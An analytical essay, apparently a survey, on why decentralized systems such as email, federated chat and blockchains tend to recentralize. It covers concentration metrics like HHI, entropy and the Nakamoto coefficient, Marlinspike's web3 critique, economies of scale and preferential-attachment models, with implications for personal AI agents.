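# Why decentralized systems that promise individual control tend to recentralize, and what this predicts for personal AI

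## What individual control means and how its loss is measured

A decentralized design is an architecture that works without any single operator. An operator is whoever runs a service that others depend on, and can therefore read, change, price or refuse it. Email, the web, social networks such as Mastodon, cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, and personal data stores all have decentralized designs. A personal data store is a repository that an individual controls and that applications must request data from. The designers of these systems wanted people to be able to write to each other, publish or hold property without depending on one company. Recentralization is the return of effective control over such a system to one or a few operators. Dricot and Pereira (2018), in *SoK*, observed it across the Internet and attributed it to ordinary economics, since renting space from a large company is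 cheaper and often more secure than running a server. The same could happen to personal AI, meaning an AI agent that acts for one person and is meant to serve that person's goals.

A person's control over their email address, cryptocurrency wallet or AI agent depends on who could read it, change it or cut it off.

When a person's email address ends in the name of a large provider, that provider stores her messages and can read them unless she encrypts them herself. It also decides which messages go to her spam folder, and if it closes her account, she loses the address too. If she had her own domain name, she could move her address to another provider, but that provider would then hold her mail. She could also run her own server, but large providers could still refuse the messages she sends. Nottingham's *RFC 9518*, a 2023 memo on centralization and Internet standards, points out that a small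 server has little recourse when this happens.

When a cryptocurrency user keeps her wallet's secret keys on her own phone, an arrangement called self-custody, no company can spend her coins. The ledger is public, so anyone can read her balance, though they may not know it is hers. A majority of the parties who add transactions to the ledger could keep hers out. If she left the coins with an exchange instead, the exchange would hold the keys and could freeze her account by itself.

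If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, that company can read what she tells the agent, replace the model behind it, or end her access. She might instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on sufficient hardware. She would then hold those powers herself, at least over the model, but the agent would still have to send its messages through the email provider.

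All three cases fit Nottingham's definition of centralization, in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" the use of an Internet function.

### Machines, owners and decisions

People call a system decentralized because it runs on many machines, many people own the assets or data in it, or many people have a say in how it works. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

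Google's data centers contain many machines under one authority. In *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy*, Troncoso, Isaakidis and colleagues (2017) call such a system distributed. They call a system decentralized only if several authorities control different components and no authority is fully trusted by all the others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the same distinction in an essay reprinted by FEE as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He counts how many computers make up a system separately from how many people or organizations ultimately control them.

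Owning the data does not determine whether a system is decentralized either. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of an AI model locally on their own data, and a central server combines the updates. Machine-learning researchers often call this decentralized because the data stay with the participants. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, object that every participant depends on the one server, which makes the system centralized by the oldest network definitions. They also found no definition of decentralization shared across the branches of computer science.

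Ownership, transfers and the power to change the rules can be concentrated to different degrees in the same system. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) examined 90 days of transfers of UNI, a token whose holders vote on the rules of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum. A tiny fraction of addresses owned nearly all the tokens, yet no small group dominated the transfers. Of the fifty largest senders, only five held enough UNI to propose a rule change, and two addresses held enough votes to reach a quorum. Someone who looked only at transfers would have called the system dispersed and missed that a handful of mostly inactive holders could change its rules.

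### Protocols, federation and layers

A protocol is a public set of rules that lets independently run programs work together. Email uses a protocol called SMTP, which specifies how one server passes a message to the next, and anyone may run a server that follows it. Federation means that each user joins one of many independent servers and the servers exchange messages, so people can choose who runs their server and still reach everyone else.

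It does so only while the operators cooperate. Google Talk, a chat service, once exchanged messages with other servers over a federated protocol called XMPP, and became by far the largest participant. Google withdrew in 2013. According to Dricot and Pereira, people on other servers then had to open Google accounts to keep chatting with friends on Google's service, including people who had chosen their own server to avoid relying on Google.

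A layer is one of the separable functions that a system needs, such as storage, identity, search or computing, and each layer may have different operators. In the Domain Name System, which turns names like example.org into network addresses, the lookup layer is dispersed across thousands of local servers, and a user can switch from one to another. The naming layer is concentrated in a single root, which one organization, ICANN, oversees, and the lookup servers could hardly give consistent answers without it. Nottingham adds that attempts to decentralize a function often just move the concentration into its governance, software or hosting. Lower layers matter as well, since a network provider can block or slow a service that is itself fully dispersed.

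So "is it decentralized?" has no answer until someone names the layer.

### Putting a number on concentration

Several formulas use a single number to summarize how a layer's users, data or traffic are divided among its operators.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each operator's percentage share of a system. Squaring gives the large operators most of the weight. The index approaches 0 when many operators of equal size divide the system and reaches 10,000 when one operator has the whole system. Competition authorities use it to judge mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classifies a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers measure blockchains, and Are We Decentralized Yet?, a website that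 tracks social networks and web services, use an older threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, so a score between 1,800 and 2,500 is highly concentrated only by the Department's standard.

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, expresses how hard it is to guess which operator serves a user picked at random. With shares p₁, p₂ and so on written as fractions,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

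A single operator gives 0. Operators with equal shares give the natural logarithm of their number, which is the highest possible value for that many operators. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which makes their figures about 1.44 times as large.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the fewest operators that together hold 51% of the total. Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, proposed it in 2017 for blockchains, where a party that controls most of the block production can spend the same coins twice. (Anything over half is enough for that. Ovezik and colleagues trace the extra percentage point to the popular phrase "51% attack".)

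If twenty servers each have 5% of the users, the HHI is 20 × 5² = 500 and the entropy is ln 20, or about 3.0. Ten servers hold only 50%, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 11. If one server instead has 60% of the users and eight others have 5% each, the large server adds 3,600 to the HHI and each small one adds 25, for a total of 3,800. The large server adds 0.31 to the entropy and each small one adds 0.15, for a total of about 1.5. The Nakamoto coefficient is 1, because the large server passes 51% alone.

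The table sets these beside two further cases and adds a fourth measure, the Gini coefficient.

| Shares of users | HHI | Entropy (natural log) | Nakamoto | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty servers with 5% each | 500 | 3.0 | 11 | 0 |
| One with 60%, eight with 5% each | 3,800 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.49 |
| One with 51%, a thousand sharing 49% equally | 2,603 | 4.1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| One with 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

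The Gini coefficient, which comes from the study of income, runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one member of a large population has everything. Researchers have used it widely on blockchains, but it is a poor guide here because it measures inequality among the members present, not how many there are. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score is 0, perfect equality, whether one operator has everything, two have half each or four have a quarter each. If the eight small servers in the second row of the table shut down and their users moved to the large one, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.49 to 0, and a reader who took a low score to mean dispersal would mistake a monopoly for an improvement. The score also depends heavily on who counts as present. Ovezik and colleagues show that holdings of 3, 2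 and 1 score 0.22, but adding a fourth member with nothing raises the score to 0.42.

Researchers disagree about which of the other measures to prefer. Ju and colleagues favor entropy because it responds to changes among small operators and can distinguish between highly dispersed systems even when their HHIs are all close to zero. Ovezik and colleagues distrust it because it can be high even when one operator dominates. In the third row, one server holds a majority, yet the entropy is higher than that of twenty equal servers. This objection seems to matter more for judging whether control has returned to one or a few operators, so the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient are the figures to look at first.

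The Nakamoto coefficient only suits systems with a threshold beyond which a coalition controls the whole system. Blockchains have one, which is half for some and a third for others. A social network usually has no such threshold. Even a server with 60% of the accounts cannot edit posts on other servers, though it may have other power over them.

Srinivasan and Lee also suggested scoring a whole system by the lowest coefficient among its essential layers. By that rule, both Bitcoin and Ethereum scored 1 in 2017, because one program ran on most of each network's computers. But the result depends on which layers count as essential. Someone who sees no danger in a shared program would leave software off the list and get a higher score. Srinivasan and Lee note that adding "founder and spokesman" to the list gives Ethereum a 1 whatever its software.

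### What shares leave out

All of these figures are calculated from a list of operators, which can be wrong. Suppose one company secretly owns eleven of the twenty equal servers. The true HHI is then 3,250 instead of 500, and the Nakamoto coefficient is 1 instead of 11. *Are We Decentralized Yet?* merges servers known to share an owner, including two large Mastodon servers run by one organization. But fourteen of the twenty sets of blockchain measurements that Ovezik and colleagues tabulated did not group addresses by owner, which probably made those systems look more dispersed than they were. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes an index that traces control through chains of corporate shareholdings, but the index requires ownership records, which do not exist for hidden owners.

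Reasonable choices of method can determine whether a system counts as concentrated. Liu and colleagues tried different defensible choices about which UNI holders to count, which types of address to exclude, what period to cover and whether to merge addresses with a common owner. These choices moved the HHI of token balances from 109 to 2,336, from the bottom of the Justice Department's scale to well inside "highly concentrated", while the Gini coefficient changed by less than 0.003. A single published figure for a system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the choices that produced it, and comparing figures over time is safer than comparing them between two studies.

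These measures also omit legal exposure. *GPoS* (2025) compares two blockchains. One has a Nakamoto coefficient of 100, but all its validators (the parties that approve transactions) are in one data center. The other has a coefficient of 20 and validators around the world. By this measure the first is five times as dispersed, yet one court order or power cut could stop it. Buterin's essay describes a similar case, in which 70% of a currency's miners work in one country and that country's government seizes their equipment.

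For individual control, the most serious gap in the four measures is that they ignore how easily people can leave. Suppose two networks each have one operator with 60% of the users. In the first, anyone can move to a competitor in an afternoon and keep their name, messages and contacts, which is known as credible exit. In the second, people who leave lose all three. The two networks would get identical scores on all four measures, although only the first operator has to keep its users content. Nottingham regards the ability to switch as a core check on centralization, and it has to be judged separately, by looking at what happens to people who try.

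### The claim under test

The claim that decentralized systems tend to recentralize can be stated in a form that evidence could refute: in most systems with a decentralized design, control over a layer that users need is at first spread among many independent operators, but over the years it becomes concentrated in one or a few, whom users cannot leave without losing their identity, data or contacts.

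A system that one company has dominated since launch never decentralized, so it does not count as recentralizing. The layer measured has to be one that users need, and it has to be chosen before measurement, because almost every system is concentrated at some layer and a search for one will succeed. The claim is about most systems, so one system that stays dispersed does not refute it, though it does show that recentralization is not inevitable.

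One kind of evidence against the claim that decentralized systems tend to recentralize would be a system whose control disperses as it ages. Ju and colleagues report something close to this for cryptocurrency. Across seven blockchains and more than fifteen years, most of the layers they measured became more dispersed, with recent reversals in Bitcoin mining, software development and the marketplaces for digital collectibles. They did not merge addresses that secretly share an owner, so the true dispersal may be smaller than they found but not larger. Even so, the trend they report fits the claim poorly.

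The other is a concentrated system whose users nevertheless leave freely. Dricot and Pereira call a system "softly uncentralisable" if its users can stop trusting any authority at any time without affecting the system. Their example is open-source software, where one team may direct a project for years, but only as long as the contributors accept it, since anyone can copy the code and carry on under another name. To count against the claim, such an exit has to work in practice. The best evidence is that a number of people have left and kept what they had. Where hardly anyone has left, the users may be satisfied or they may be stuck, and market shares don't show which.

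## The view that most people prefer to have things run for them

One explanation of recentralization is that most people never wanted to operate anything themselves, so they hand the work to a company as soon as one offers to do it. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, made this case in *My first impressions of web3* (2022). Supporters of web3, a name for services that run on blockchains, expected it to take power back from the large platforms. Marlinspike thought it would recentralize as the early web had. The early web was built on the premise that everyone would have their own web server and mail server. "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will," he wrote, and he counted "nerds" and software companies among them, so the companies that offered to run servers for others succeeded.

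His second claim is that a protocol changes much more slowly than a platform, which one company runs and can alter as it likes. People first go to an operator because they dislike running servers. The operator's service then improves faster than the open system it grew from, because the protocol is slow to change. This gives even people willing to run their own servers a reason to leave the open system.

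### Two applications and an artwork

To see what web3 was like, Marlinspike built two applications on Ethereum. Autonomous Art let anyone add to a shared picture for a fee, which rose over time and went to the earlier contributors. People had spent more than $38,000 on it by the time he wrote about it. First Derivative let people create and trade tokens that tracked the price of other tokens. Both were ordinary websites, except that the blockchain stored their records and the rules for changing them.

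A website or phone app cannot realistically hold a copy of the Ethereum blockchain, so it has to query a node, a computer that holds one. Marlinspike found that almost all applications sent their queries to one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy. The responses were unsigned, and the applications displayed them without checking. Either company could have returned false data unnoticed, and together they could see nearly everything users looked up.

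He also made a digital artwork and registered it as an NFT, a blockchain token that records who owns an item. The token contained the picture's web address but nothing to confirm what the picture should be, so Marlinspike could set his server to send different pictures to different viewers. The work showed one picture on OpenSea, the dominant NFT marketplace, another on a rival marketplace, and a pile of excrement in the wallet of anyone who bought it. After a few days OpenSea removed it without explanation. It then disappeared from every wallet on Marlinspike's device, although he still held the keys and the token was still on the blockchain. MetaMask, a popular wallet, relied on outside companies for its data. It got the user's balance from Infura, recent transactions from Etherscan and the list of artworks from OpenSea, which no longer returned anything for his address.

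The episode shows how an operator can regain control over something whose owner holds the keys, but it is weaker evidence about what people want. Marlinspike wrote that most participants "don't even know or care" that this is happening, and people who do not know about an intermediary have not chosen it. The wallet makers had little choice either. Marlinspike himself asks what else they could have done, since Ethereum's design left no practical way for a phone to take part as a peer.

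### Why a protocol changes slowly

Marlinspike had already made the argument about speed in *Reflections*, a 2016 post under his username moxie0, and in *The ecosystem is moving*, a December 2019 talk at a hacker congress.

Suppose someone wants to add encryption to an open chat protocol. They first have to write a public specification and persuade the developers of competing programs to accept it. Each developer then has to build the feature, the people who run servers have to install the new version, and users have to update their apps. Until nearly everyone has updated, the feature works only between people who both have it, and a sender cannot tell whether the recipient does. Developers who add it early therefore gain little, which gives the others a reason to wait. A company that runs the servers and writes the app can build the feature and send everyone the update without waiting for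 anyone else.

Developers can add extensions to XMPP, the protocol that Google Talk once used, but they adopted extensions so unevenly that someone sending a video could not be sure the recipient's app would support it. WhatsApp, which Marlinspike describes as a centralized version of XMPP, used a single software update to give over a billion users end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Marlinspike also compares IRC, a chat protocol from the 1980s, with Slack, a workplace chat service. In 2022 people were still trying to agree on a reliable way to share video over IRC, while Slack's users could make emoji of their own faces.

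He found the same problem in web3. The Ethereum standard for NFTs doesn't cover royalties, so OpenSea set up its own system for paying artists, and an artist who wants royalties depends on OpenSea as well as on the blockchain. *Answering Moxie's web3 piece* objects that developers had already drafted a royalty standard and that OpenSea would probably have to adopt it. But a draft is only the first of the steps above, and OpenSea did not have to wait for one before setting up its own system.

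Daniel Gultsch, who develops an XMPP app called Conversations, attributes the delay to a lack of money. In *An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* he argues that XMPP already has the extensions that mobile phones require, and that most apps lack them because volunteers write those apps in their spare time. Conversations, which even critics of XMPP praise, has a full-time developer. Gultsch also points to HTML, the open standard for web pages, which changed enormously over twenty years while companies paid large teams to work on browsers. HTML is a good counterexample to the idea that open standards stop changing. But it may have changed quickly partly because only a few large browser makers had to implement it, and they can agree more easily than hundreds of small developers.

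The team behind Matrix, an open protocol for federated messaging, had earlier built a centralized messaging system, so it could compare the two. Matrix's *On Privacy versus Freedom* (2020) reports that the open design took about six times as long to reach the same set of features. The team also said it could by then release a new feature as fast as centralized competitors, though it was still finishing encryption by default and had hundreds of proposed changes to the protocol waiting. These are the team's estimates of its own work, but it was arguing for federation and had no reason to exaggerate the difference. With enough money, an open protocol can probably develop as quickly as a centralized platform, but it would have to spend much more.

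In *Some people want to run their own servers*, André Staltz, whose app Manyverse lets phones act as servers, agrees that protocols change more slowly than platforms but argues that this isn't always a fault. Signal itself depends on telephone numbers and the Internet's basic protocols, which are useful because they hardly change. Marlinspike had conceded part of this in 2016, when he wrote that federation gives users more say over which changes they accept. If Staltz is right, slowness drives people to platforms mainly where they expect regular new features.

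### How many people want a server

Staltz objects mainly to the word "people". He estimates that about 0.2% of Mastodon's users run a server, and the whole network depends on them. This refutes the absolute claim that even nerds do not want to run servers, but not the claim about most people, since the other 99.8% rely on somebody else.

His figure exposes a gap in Marlinspike's argument, however. If one user in 500 runs a server, a network of a million people has 2,000 servers, and if those were equal in size the HHI would be 5, almost the bottom of the scale. So a dislike of running servers can explain why people depend on operators, but it cannot by itself explain why so many depend on the same one. In January 2020, about 35% of the active users that Matrix could see were on the project's own server, which is enough to add 1,225 to the HHI. Marlinspike attributes this kind of concentration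 to the difficulty of running a reliable service. The wish to avoid effort may also explain some of it, since joining the best-known server is less trouble than comparing hundreds of others.

*Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds* (Gröber, Lenau et al., 2024) directly measures how many people host their own software. It reports a 2022 survey of 1,505 Americans, in a sample that matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents said which of several dozen programs they used privately and which of them they had set up themselves on a server, either at home or rented. At most 8.4% were self-hosters, and about half of those ran a website. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the people whom the researchers had classed as not hosting anything said that they did after they read a definition, but even counting them, most of the public hosts nothing.

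But the survey measured what people do, and they might act differently if running a server were easier. Technical skill and a background in IT predicted who ran a server, while concern about privacy did not. Perhaps people worry about privacy but not enough to do any work for it, or perhaps many would like a server but only the skilled can manage one. Gröber and colleagues suspect serious usability problems, and point out that they studied only current hosts, which leaves out anyone who tried and gave up.

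Olivier Forget, who is building a personal server system called Dropserver, blames the products for how few people run their own servers. In *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will"*, he describes a relative who isn't a hobbyist but played music at a family gathering by streaming it from a storage box at home in another state. People buy such boxes to store a lot of large files and end up running a server without intending to. Forget thinks other services could spread the same way if setup took ten minutes and updates were automatic. A participant in *Web3*, a forum thread about the essay, similarly wrote that people will gladly run servers but do not want to administer them.

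Unlike Staltz's objection, this one applies to most people, because it attributes their choice to the amount of work involved, which better products could reduce, rather than to a fixed preference. Forget offers only "vague possibilities" as reasons for buying another box, and he expects most of Dropserver's own users to rely on a cloud service. He does not discuss a further difficulty, which is that the owner of a box that updates itself still depends on an operator, because whoever supplies the updates can change what the box does.

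### Checking the operator's answers

Other replies accept that companies will run the servers and try to make those companies less powerful. David Wong, a cryptographer, describes one method in *In response to Moxie's doubts on web3, and about ultra light clients*. On some blockchains, a committee signs every block of transactions. A phone that has the committee's public keys can request a balance from a company such as Infura and receive a proof with the answer. The phone can then check that a large enough majority of the committee signed the corresponding block, so Infura could no longer lie about the balance.

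Bitcoin had a comparable feature from the start. In *Re: Moxie on Web3* (2022), an early Bitcoin developer recalls helping to build an Android wallet that downloaded only a short header for each block. For each payment to or from its user, the wallet also received a chain of digital fingerprints tying the payment to a header. Marlinspike was therefore wrong to suggest that no blockchain lets a phone check things for itself. The wallet attracted many users, but it was never quite as fast as rivals that queried a central database. The developer noticed that users cared much more about speed than about the privacy his design could offer, which supports Marlinspike's view of what users want.

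Ethereum now has a similar tool, Helios. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum may finally kill "trust me" wallets in 2026*, it starts in about two seconds and checks what a provider sends, though it still needs the provider for some of the data.

Kemp (2022), in *Interesting discussion of Web 3.0*, replied to Wong that none of this alters the balance of power between a client and a server. That goes too far, because a company that cannot lie undetected has lost some power. But it can still refuse to answer, and in Wong's scheme it still sees the question. Wong concedes that nobody will adopt such checks unless users care about them. Marlinspike recommends much the same approach, which is to assume that people will not run servers and to use cryptography to limit what the operator can do. Signal's server, for instance, stores each group's membership list in encrypted form, and a member can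 prove that she belongs without revealing who she is. Lighter software would therefore make dependence on an operator less dangerous, but it doesn't show that most people would rather do without one.

Vitalik Buterin replied that he agreed with much of the criticism of web3 as it stood, but he blamed a shortage of funding and technical resources and expected better tools in time (Barrett, 2022, *Signal's Moxie Marlinspike blasts Web3*). Four years later, according to Crypto Valley Journal, he said that Ethereum had lost ground and that nodes had become too difficult to run.

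*On Building a Better Web* (2022) quotes the investor Chris Dixon, who thought it would not matter much if web3 services were centralized, because users could take their data elsewhere. Marlinspike's artwork was portable in that sense, but it still vanished from his wallets.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, systems that require more effort from their users should recentralize more. Very few people would run a mail server, because it needs ongoing attention. More people would keep their own wallet keys, because that takes some care but little ongoing work. Within a single system, users would keep the parts that need little attention and hand over the rest, as MetaMask's users did when they kept their own keys and left the lookups to Infura. If the argument about speed is also right, control would concentrate sooner in services where people expect new features than in those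 they want to stay the same.

The best test of this view is a system in which running a server becomes easier, whether through better products or an AI agent that administers the server for its owner. If effort is what deters people, more of them should then run their own servers, and the largest operators should lose share. If Marlinspike's "never" is literally true, hardly anyone will start. The largest operators might keep their share anyway because of their size or the system's rules, so a test would have to count how many people start running their own servers as well as measure market share.

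## The view that open systems concentrate because size pays

Economics may explain why so many people end up with the same operator, which a dislike of running servers does not explain. If a service becomes cheaper to run or more useful as it grows, the largest operator can make the best offer. People who each choose sensibly will then together concentrate the system, without anyone being lazy or acting in bad faith.

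Control concentrated in one simulation even though no company colluded or aimed for it. *Spontaneous centralization of control in a network of company ownerships* (Krause, Peixoto and Bornholdt, 2013) models 30,000 companies that buy shares in one another, and those that control more can buy more. A core of about 45 companies ended up controlling some 57% of the total.

### Rosenthal's argument

David Rosenthal, an engineer who co-founded LOCKSS, a digital preservation network for libraries, applied this reasoning to decentralized systems in *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (2024), a talk at Berkeley. He had worked out the core of it in a blog post, *Economies of Scale in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2014), after one group of Bitcoin miners temporarily controlled 51% of the network's computing power.

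His argument begins with security. If anyone can join a network, an attacker can create thousands of fake participants and outvote the real ones, which is called a Sybil attack. Bitcoin makes this expensive by requiring miners, who add transactions to the ledger, to use computing power. Miners have costs to cover, and no central authority collects fees for them, so the system pays them in its own coins.

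Rosenthal argues that each miner's income should be proportional to the computing power they contribute. If income rose faster, several miners could earn more by posing as one. But costs rise more slowly than contributions, because a warehouse full of machines costs less per machine than one machine at home. Larger miners therefore keep more of their income as profit, which they can spend on growing, until a few dominate.

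Large miners also get new hardware first, because manufacturers favor their best customers. In 2014 the network's computing power was doubling every three or four weeks, so a small miner whose machine arrived a month late had already lost about half of the machine's potential lifetime earnings.

Miners have another reason to combine. Bitcoin issues a reward about every ten minutes, so in a network of 600 equal miners, each would wait 100 hours on average for a reward. With 600,000 miners, the wait would be about eleven years, longer than a machine stays useful. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. The need for steady income doesn't explain why some pools are so large, though. Rosenthal quotes the computer scientist Ittay Eyal, who pointed out that a pool with well under 10% of the network's power already provides a steady income and attributed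 the popularity of very large pools mostly to convenience and trust.

When Rosenthal wrote his post in October 2014, two pools dominated mining. In a later comment under it, he counted four pools with 54% of the mining power. In an October 2024 post, he found that three pools had more than half and concluded that his argument had held up. A few pools have dominated mining throughout, but he had expected "a few, perhaps just one" to dominate, and the number has gone from one to two, then four and then three. Something appears to limit how far the largest pool can grow.

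Rosenthal's argument, as he states it, covers only networks that pay their participants. His example of one that doesn't is BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users host files without payment, and he considers it the one approach that has worked. Even there, a few large sites such as The Pirate Bay list most of the content. His own network, LOCKSS, paid no coins either, and it still became much less decentralized than he had hoped. The software was so complicated that Stanford wrote nearly all of it, and the network eventually restricted membership to make sure that its users paid. So the cost of complicated software can concentrate a network even when it pays no coins.

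### Costs that do not depend on the number of users

Suppose a server costs 600 a year plus 1 for each user. A person who runs one alone pays 601. A hundred people sharing a server pay 7 each, and 10,000 people pay 1.06 each. Almost nobody will pay 601 for something a company can supply for little more than 1.

But nearly all the savings come by the time a server has 10,000 users. Growing from there to a million saves each user less than 0.06 a year. A million people split evenly across a hundred servers would together pay about 6% more than on a single server, and the HHI would be only 100. A fixed cost of this size can end self-hosting without producing a dominant operator.

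The result changes if the operator also needs moderators, lawyers and security engineers, which might raise the fixed cost from 600 to 600,000. Each user would then cost 61 on a server with 10,000 users and 1.60 on a server with a million, and the smaller operator would struggle to survive.

The fixed cost of running some services grows with the size of the whole network. A search service has to index every post on a social network even if only ten people use the service. An Ethereum node needs a copy of the blockchain whether it answers one wallet or a million, which helps explain why the applications Marlinspike examined relied on two companies. Services like these become harder for small operators to run as the network grows.

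### Users who attract users

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. EH.net's encyclopedia entry on path dependence gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a particular track width if more connecting lines use it.

If two closed chat services have 600 and 400 members, a newcomer who wants to reach as many people as possible will choose the larger. If the services adopt a common protocol, the newcomer can reach all 1,000 people from either. Federation therefore removes the most obvious network effect, as long as both operators take part.

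The larger operator has less reason to connect, though, because its members gain only 400 contacts while members of the smaller service gain 600. If the larger service later withdraws, its members lose fewer contacts than the smaller service's members do, and newcomers again have a reason to prefer it. Google's withdrawal from XMPP fits this pattern, although the arithmetic doesn't prove that this was Google's motive.

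The economist W. Brian Arthur, whose work Rosenthal relies on, showed how a small lead can decide a whole market. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of people, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B. They arrive in random order, and each person picks one technology and keeps it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

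Suppose people who like B value it 5 points more than A, and each existing user adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. They will choose B until A is more than 50 users ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in B's favor if B gets more than 50 users ahead. Because people arrive at random, the lead wanders up and down, and it is certain to cross one of these limits eventually, after about 2,600 arrivals on average.

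Arthur concluded from this that one technology drives out the other, that nobody can predict which will win, and that the winner may be the worse of the two. He also concluded that a small subsidy to the loser will no longer help once the other has won.

### Newcomers who choose by size

In Arthur's model, people weigh what each option is worth to them. A simpler model leaves out their reasons and assumes only that large operators attract more newcomers, which physicists call preferential attachment. Barabási and Albert used it in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* to explain why a few web pages receive an enormous number of links and most receive hardly any.

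Let each newcomer join a server with probability proportional to the server's size raised to a power g. If two servers have 600 and 400 users, the larger one's chance is

600^g / (600^g + 400^g)

When g is 1, the chance is 60%, the same as the server's present share. The chance rises to 360,000 / 520,000, or about 69%, when g is 2, and falls to about 55% when g is 0.5.

Suppose the total number of users doubles each round, newcomers choose a server based on the sizes at the start of the round, and nobody leaves. If 1,000 people arrive in the first round and g is 2, about 692 of them join the larger server. It then has 1,292 of the 2,000 users, or 64.6%. The table continues the calculation for several values of g, using averages.

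| Power g | Larger server's share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 60% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| 2 | 60% | 64.6% | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Mathematicians model this process as balls falling into bins. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, describe an abrupt change in behavior at g = 1. According to *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, the bins' shares even out if g is below 1 and settle at random but lasting values if g is exactly 1. If g is above 1, one bin ends up with all but a negligible fraction of the balls.

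Luck matters most at the beginning. If g is 1 and both servers start with a single user, every final division between them is equally likely. If they instead start with 600 and 400, the larger server's final share will usually be within three percentage points of 60%. When g is above 1, the early leader is hard to catch. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves that a bin with more than half of a large number of balls will very probably keep its lead.

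Newcomers can favor large servers without knowing how large each server is. Someone who asks one random user for a recommendation and follows it will choose in proportion to size, so g is 1. Someone who asks three users and follows the majority will join a server that has 60% of the users about 65% of the time, as if g were 1.5. Someone who picks at random from a list ignores size, so g is 0. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) makes the same point about links between nodes. A new node that picks an existing node at random and follows one of its links favors well-connected nodes without any view of the whole network.

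The outcome also depends on whether new servers keep appearing. In Barabási and Albert's model, new nodes keep arriving and g is 1. An old node's links grow only as the square root of the network's age. When the network is a hundred times larger, the node has ten times as many links but only a tenth of its former share, so large hubs form without any of them dominating the network. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz found in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* that a single node connects to nearly all the others only when g is above 1. They compared their model with citation data for 783,339 scientific papers. The most cited paper had received 8,904 of the 6.7 million citations, about 0.13%. That fits a g of roughly 0.86, although a g close to 1 would also fit.

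Preferential attachment by itself therefore predicts unequal sizes, not recentralization. One operator takes over only if newcomers favor size more than proportionally, and even then this can happen slowly. With g at 1.1, the larger server in the table reaches only 66% after the population grows a thousandfold. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (2008) shows that when g is slightly above 1, a growing network can resemble the proportional case for a very long time. A few years of stable market shares therefore cannot show whether a system has settled or is slowly moving towards one dominant operator.

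### Does control return one layer up?

Gordon Brander, who writes the newsletter Squishy Computer, draws a general rule from these mechanisms. In *Centralization is inevitable*, he argues that networks develop hubs because of network effects, economies of scale and reliability, since servers that stay up keep gaining connections that failing servers lose. His rule, as quoted in notes on his posts at jzhao.xyz, is "If you decentralize, the system will recentralize, but one layer up." On the Internet, for instance, data can take many routes across independent networks, but a few companies running services on top of those networks hold much of people's data and attention.

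Rosenthal similarly predicted in 2017 that increasing returns would lead to centralized businesses on top of decentralized infrastructure. The companies that Marlinspike found between Ethereum and its users five years later fit that prediction well. However, Rosenthal had evidence to go on, because Srinivasan and Lee had already found that year that five exchanges handled most of the trade in Bitcoin, and likewise in Ethereum.

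The "one layer up" part of Brander's rule is weaker. Mining pools concentrated the layer that Bitcoin's design was supposed to disperse. Concentration also appears below that layer. Rosenthal cites a 2022 report by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that 60% of Bitcoin traffic passes through three Internet providers. Brander's own examples include server farms and cables, which lie beneath the web.

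Brander also expects concentrated networks to eventually collapse and disperse again, but he gives no timescale, so a system that disperses would fit his account as well as one that concentrates. He also infers a rich-get-richer process from the presence of hubs, and this inference is less secure than it looks. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that researchers often take the characteristic distribution of links as evidence of this process, known as preferential attachment, although networks with that distribution can differ considerably in other ways.

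The rule mostly describes what has already happened. Like the claim that decentralized systems recentralize, it becomes a prediction only if someone names in advance the layer where control will concentrate. The argument about fixed costs suggests that this should be a layer where an operator has to store or process the whole network even if the operator has few users, whether that layer is above or below the dispersed one.

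### Why blockchains cannot simply pay small participants more

If economies of scale favor large miners, a blockchain could offset them by making rewards grow more slowly than contributions. Rosenthal considered this in 2014 but noted that the software cannot measure each miner's costs. Its designers would have to keep the rewards for large contributions very low to be sure of offsetting the economies of scale, and few people would then join.

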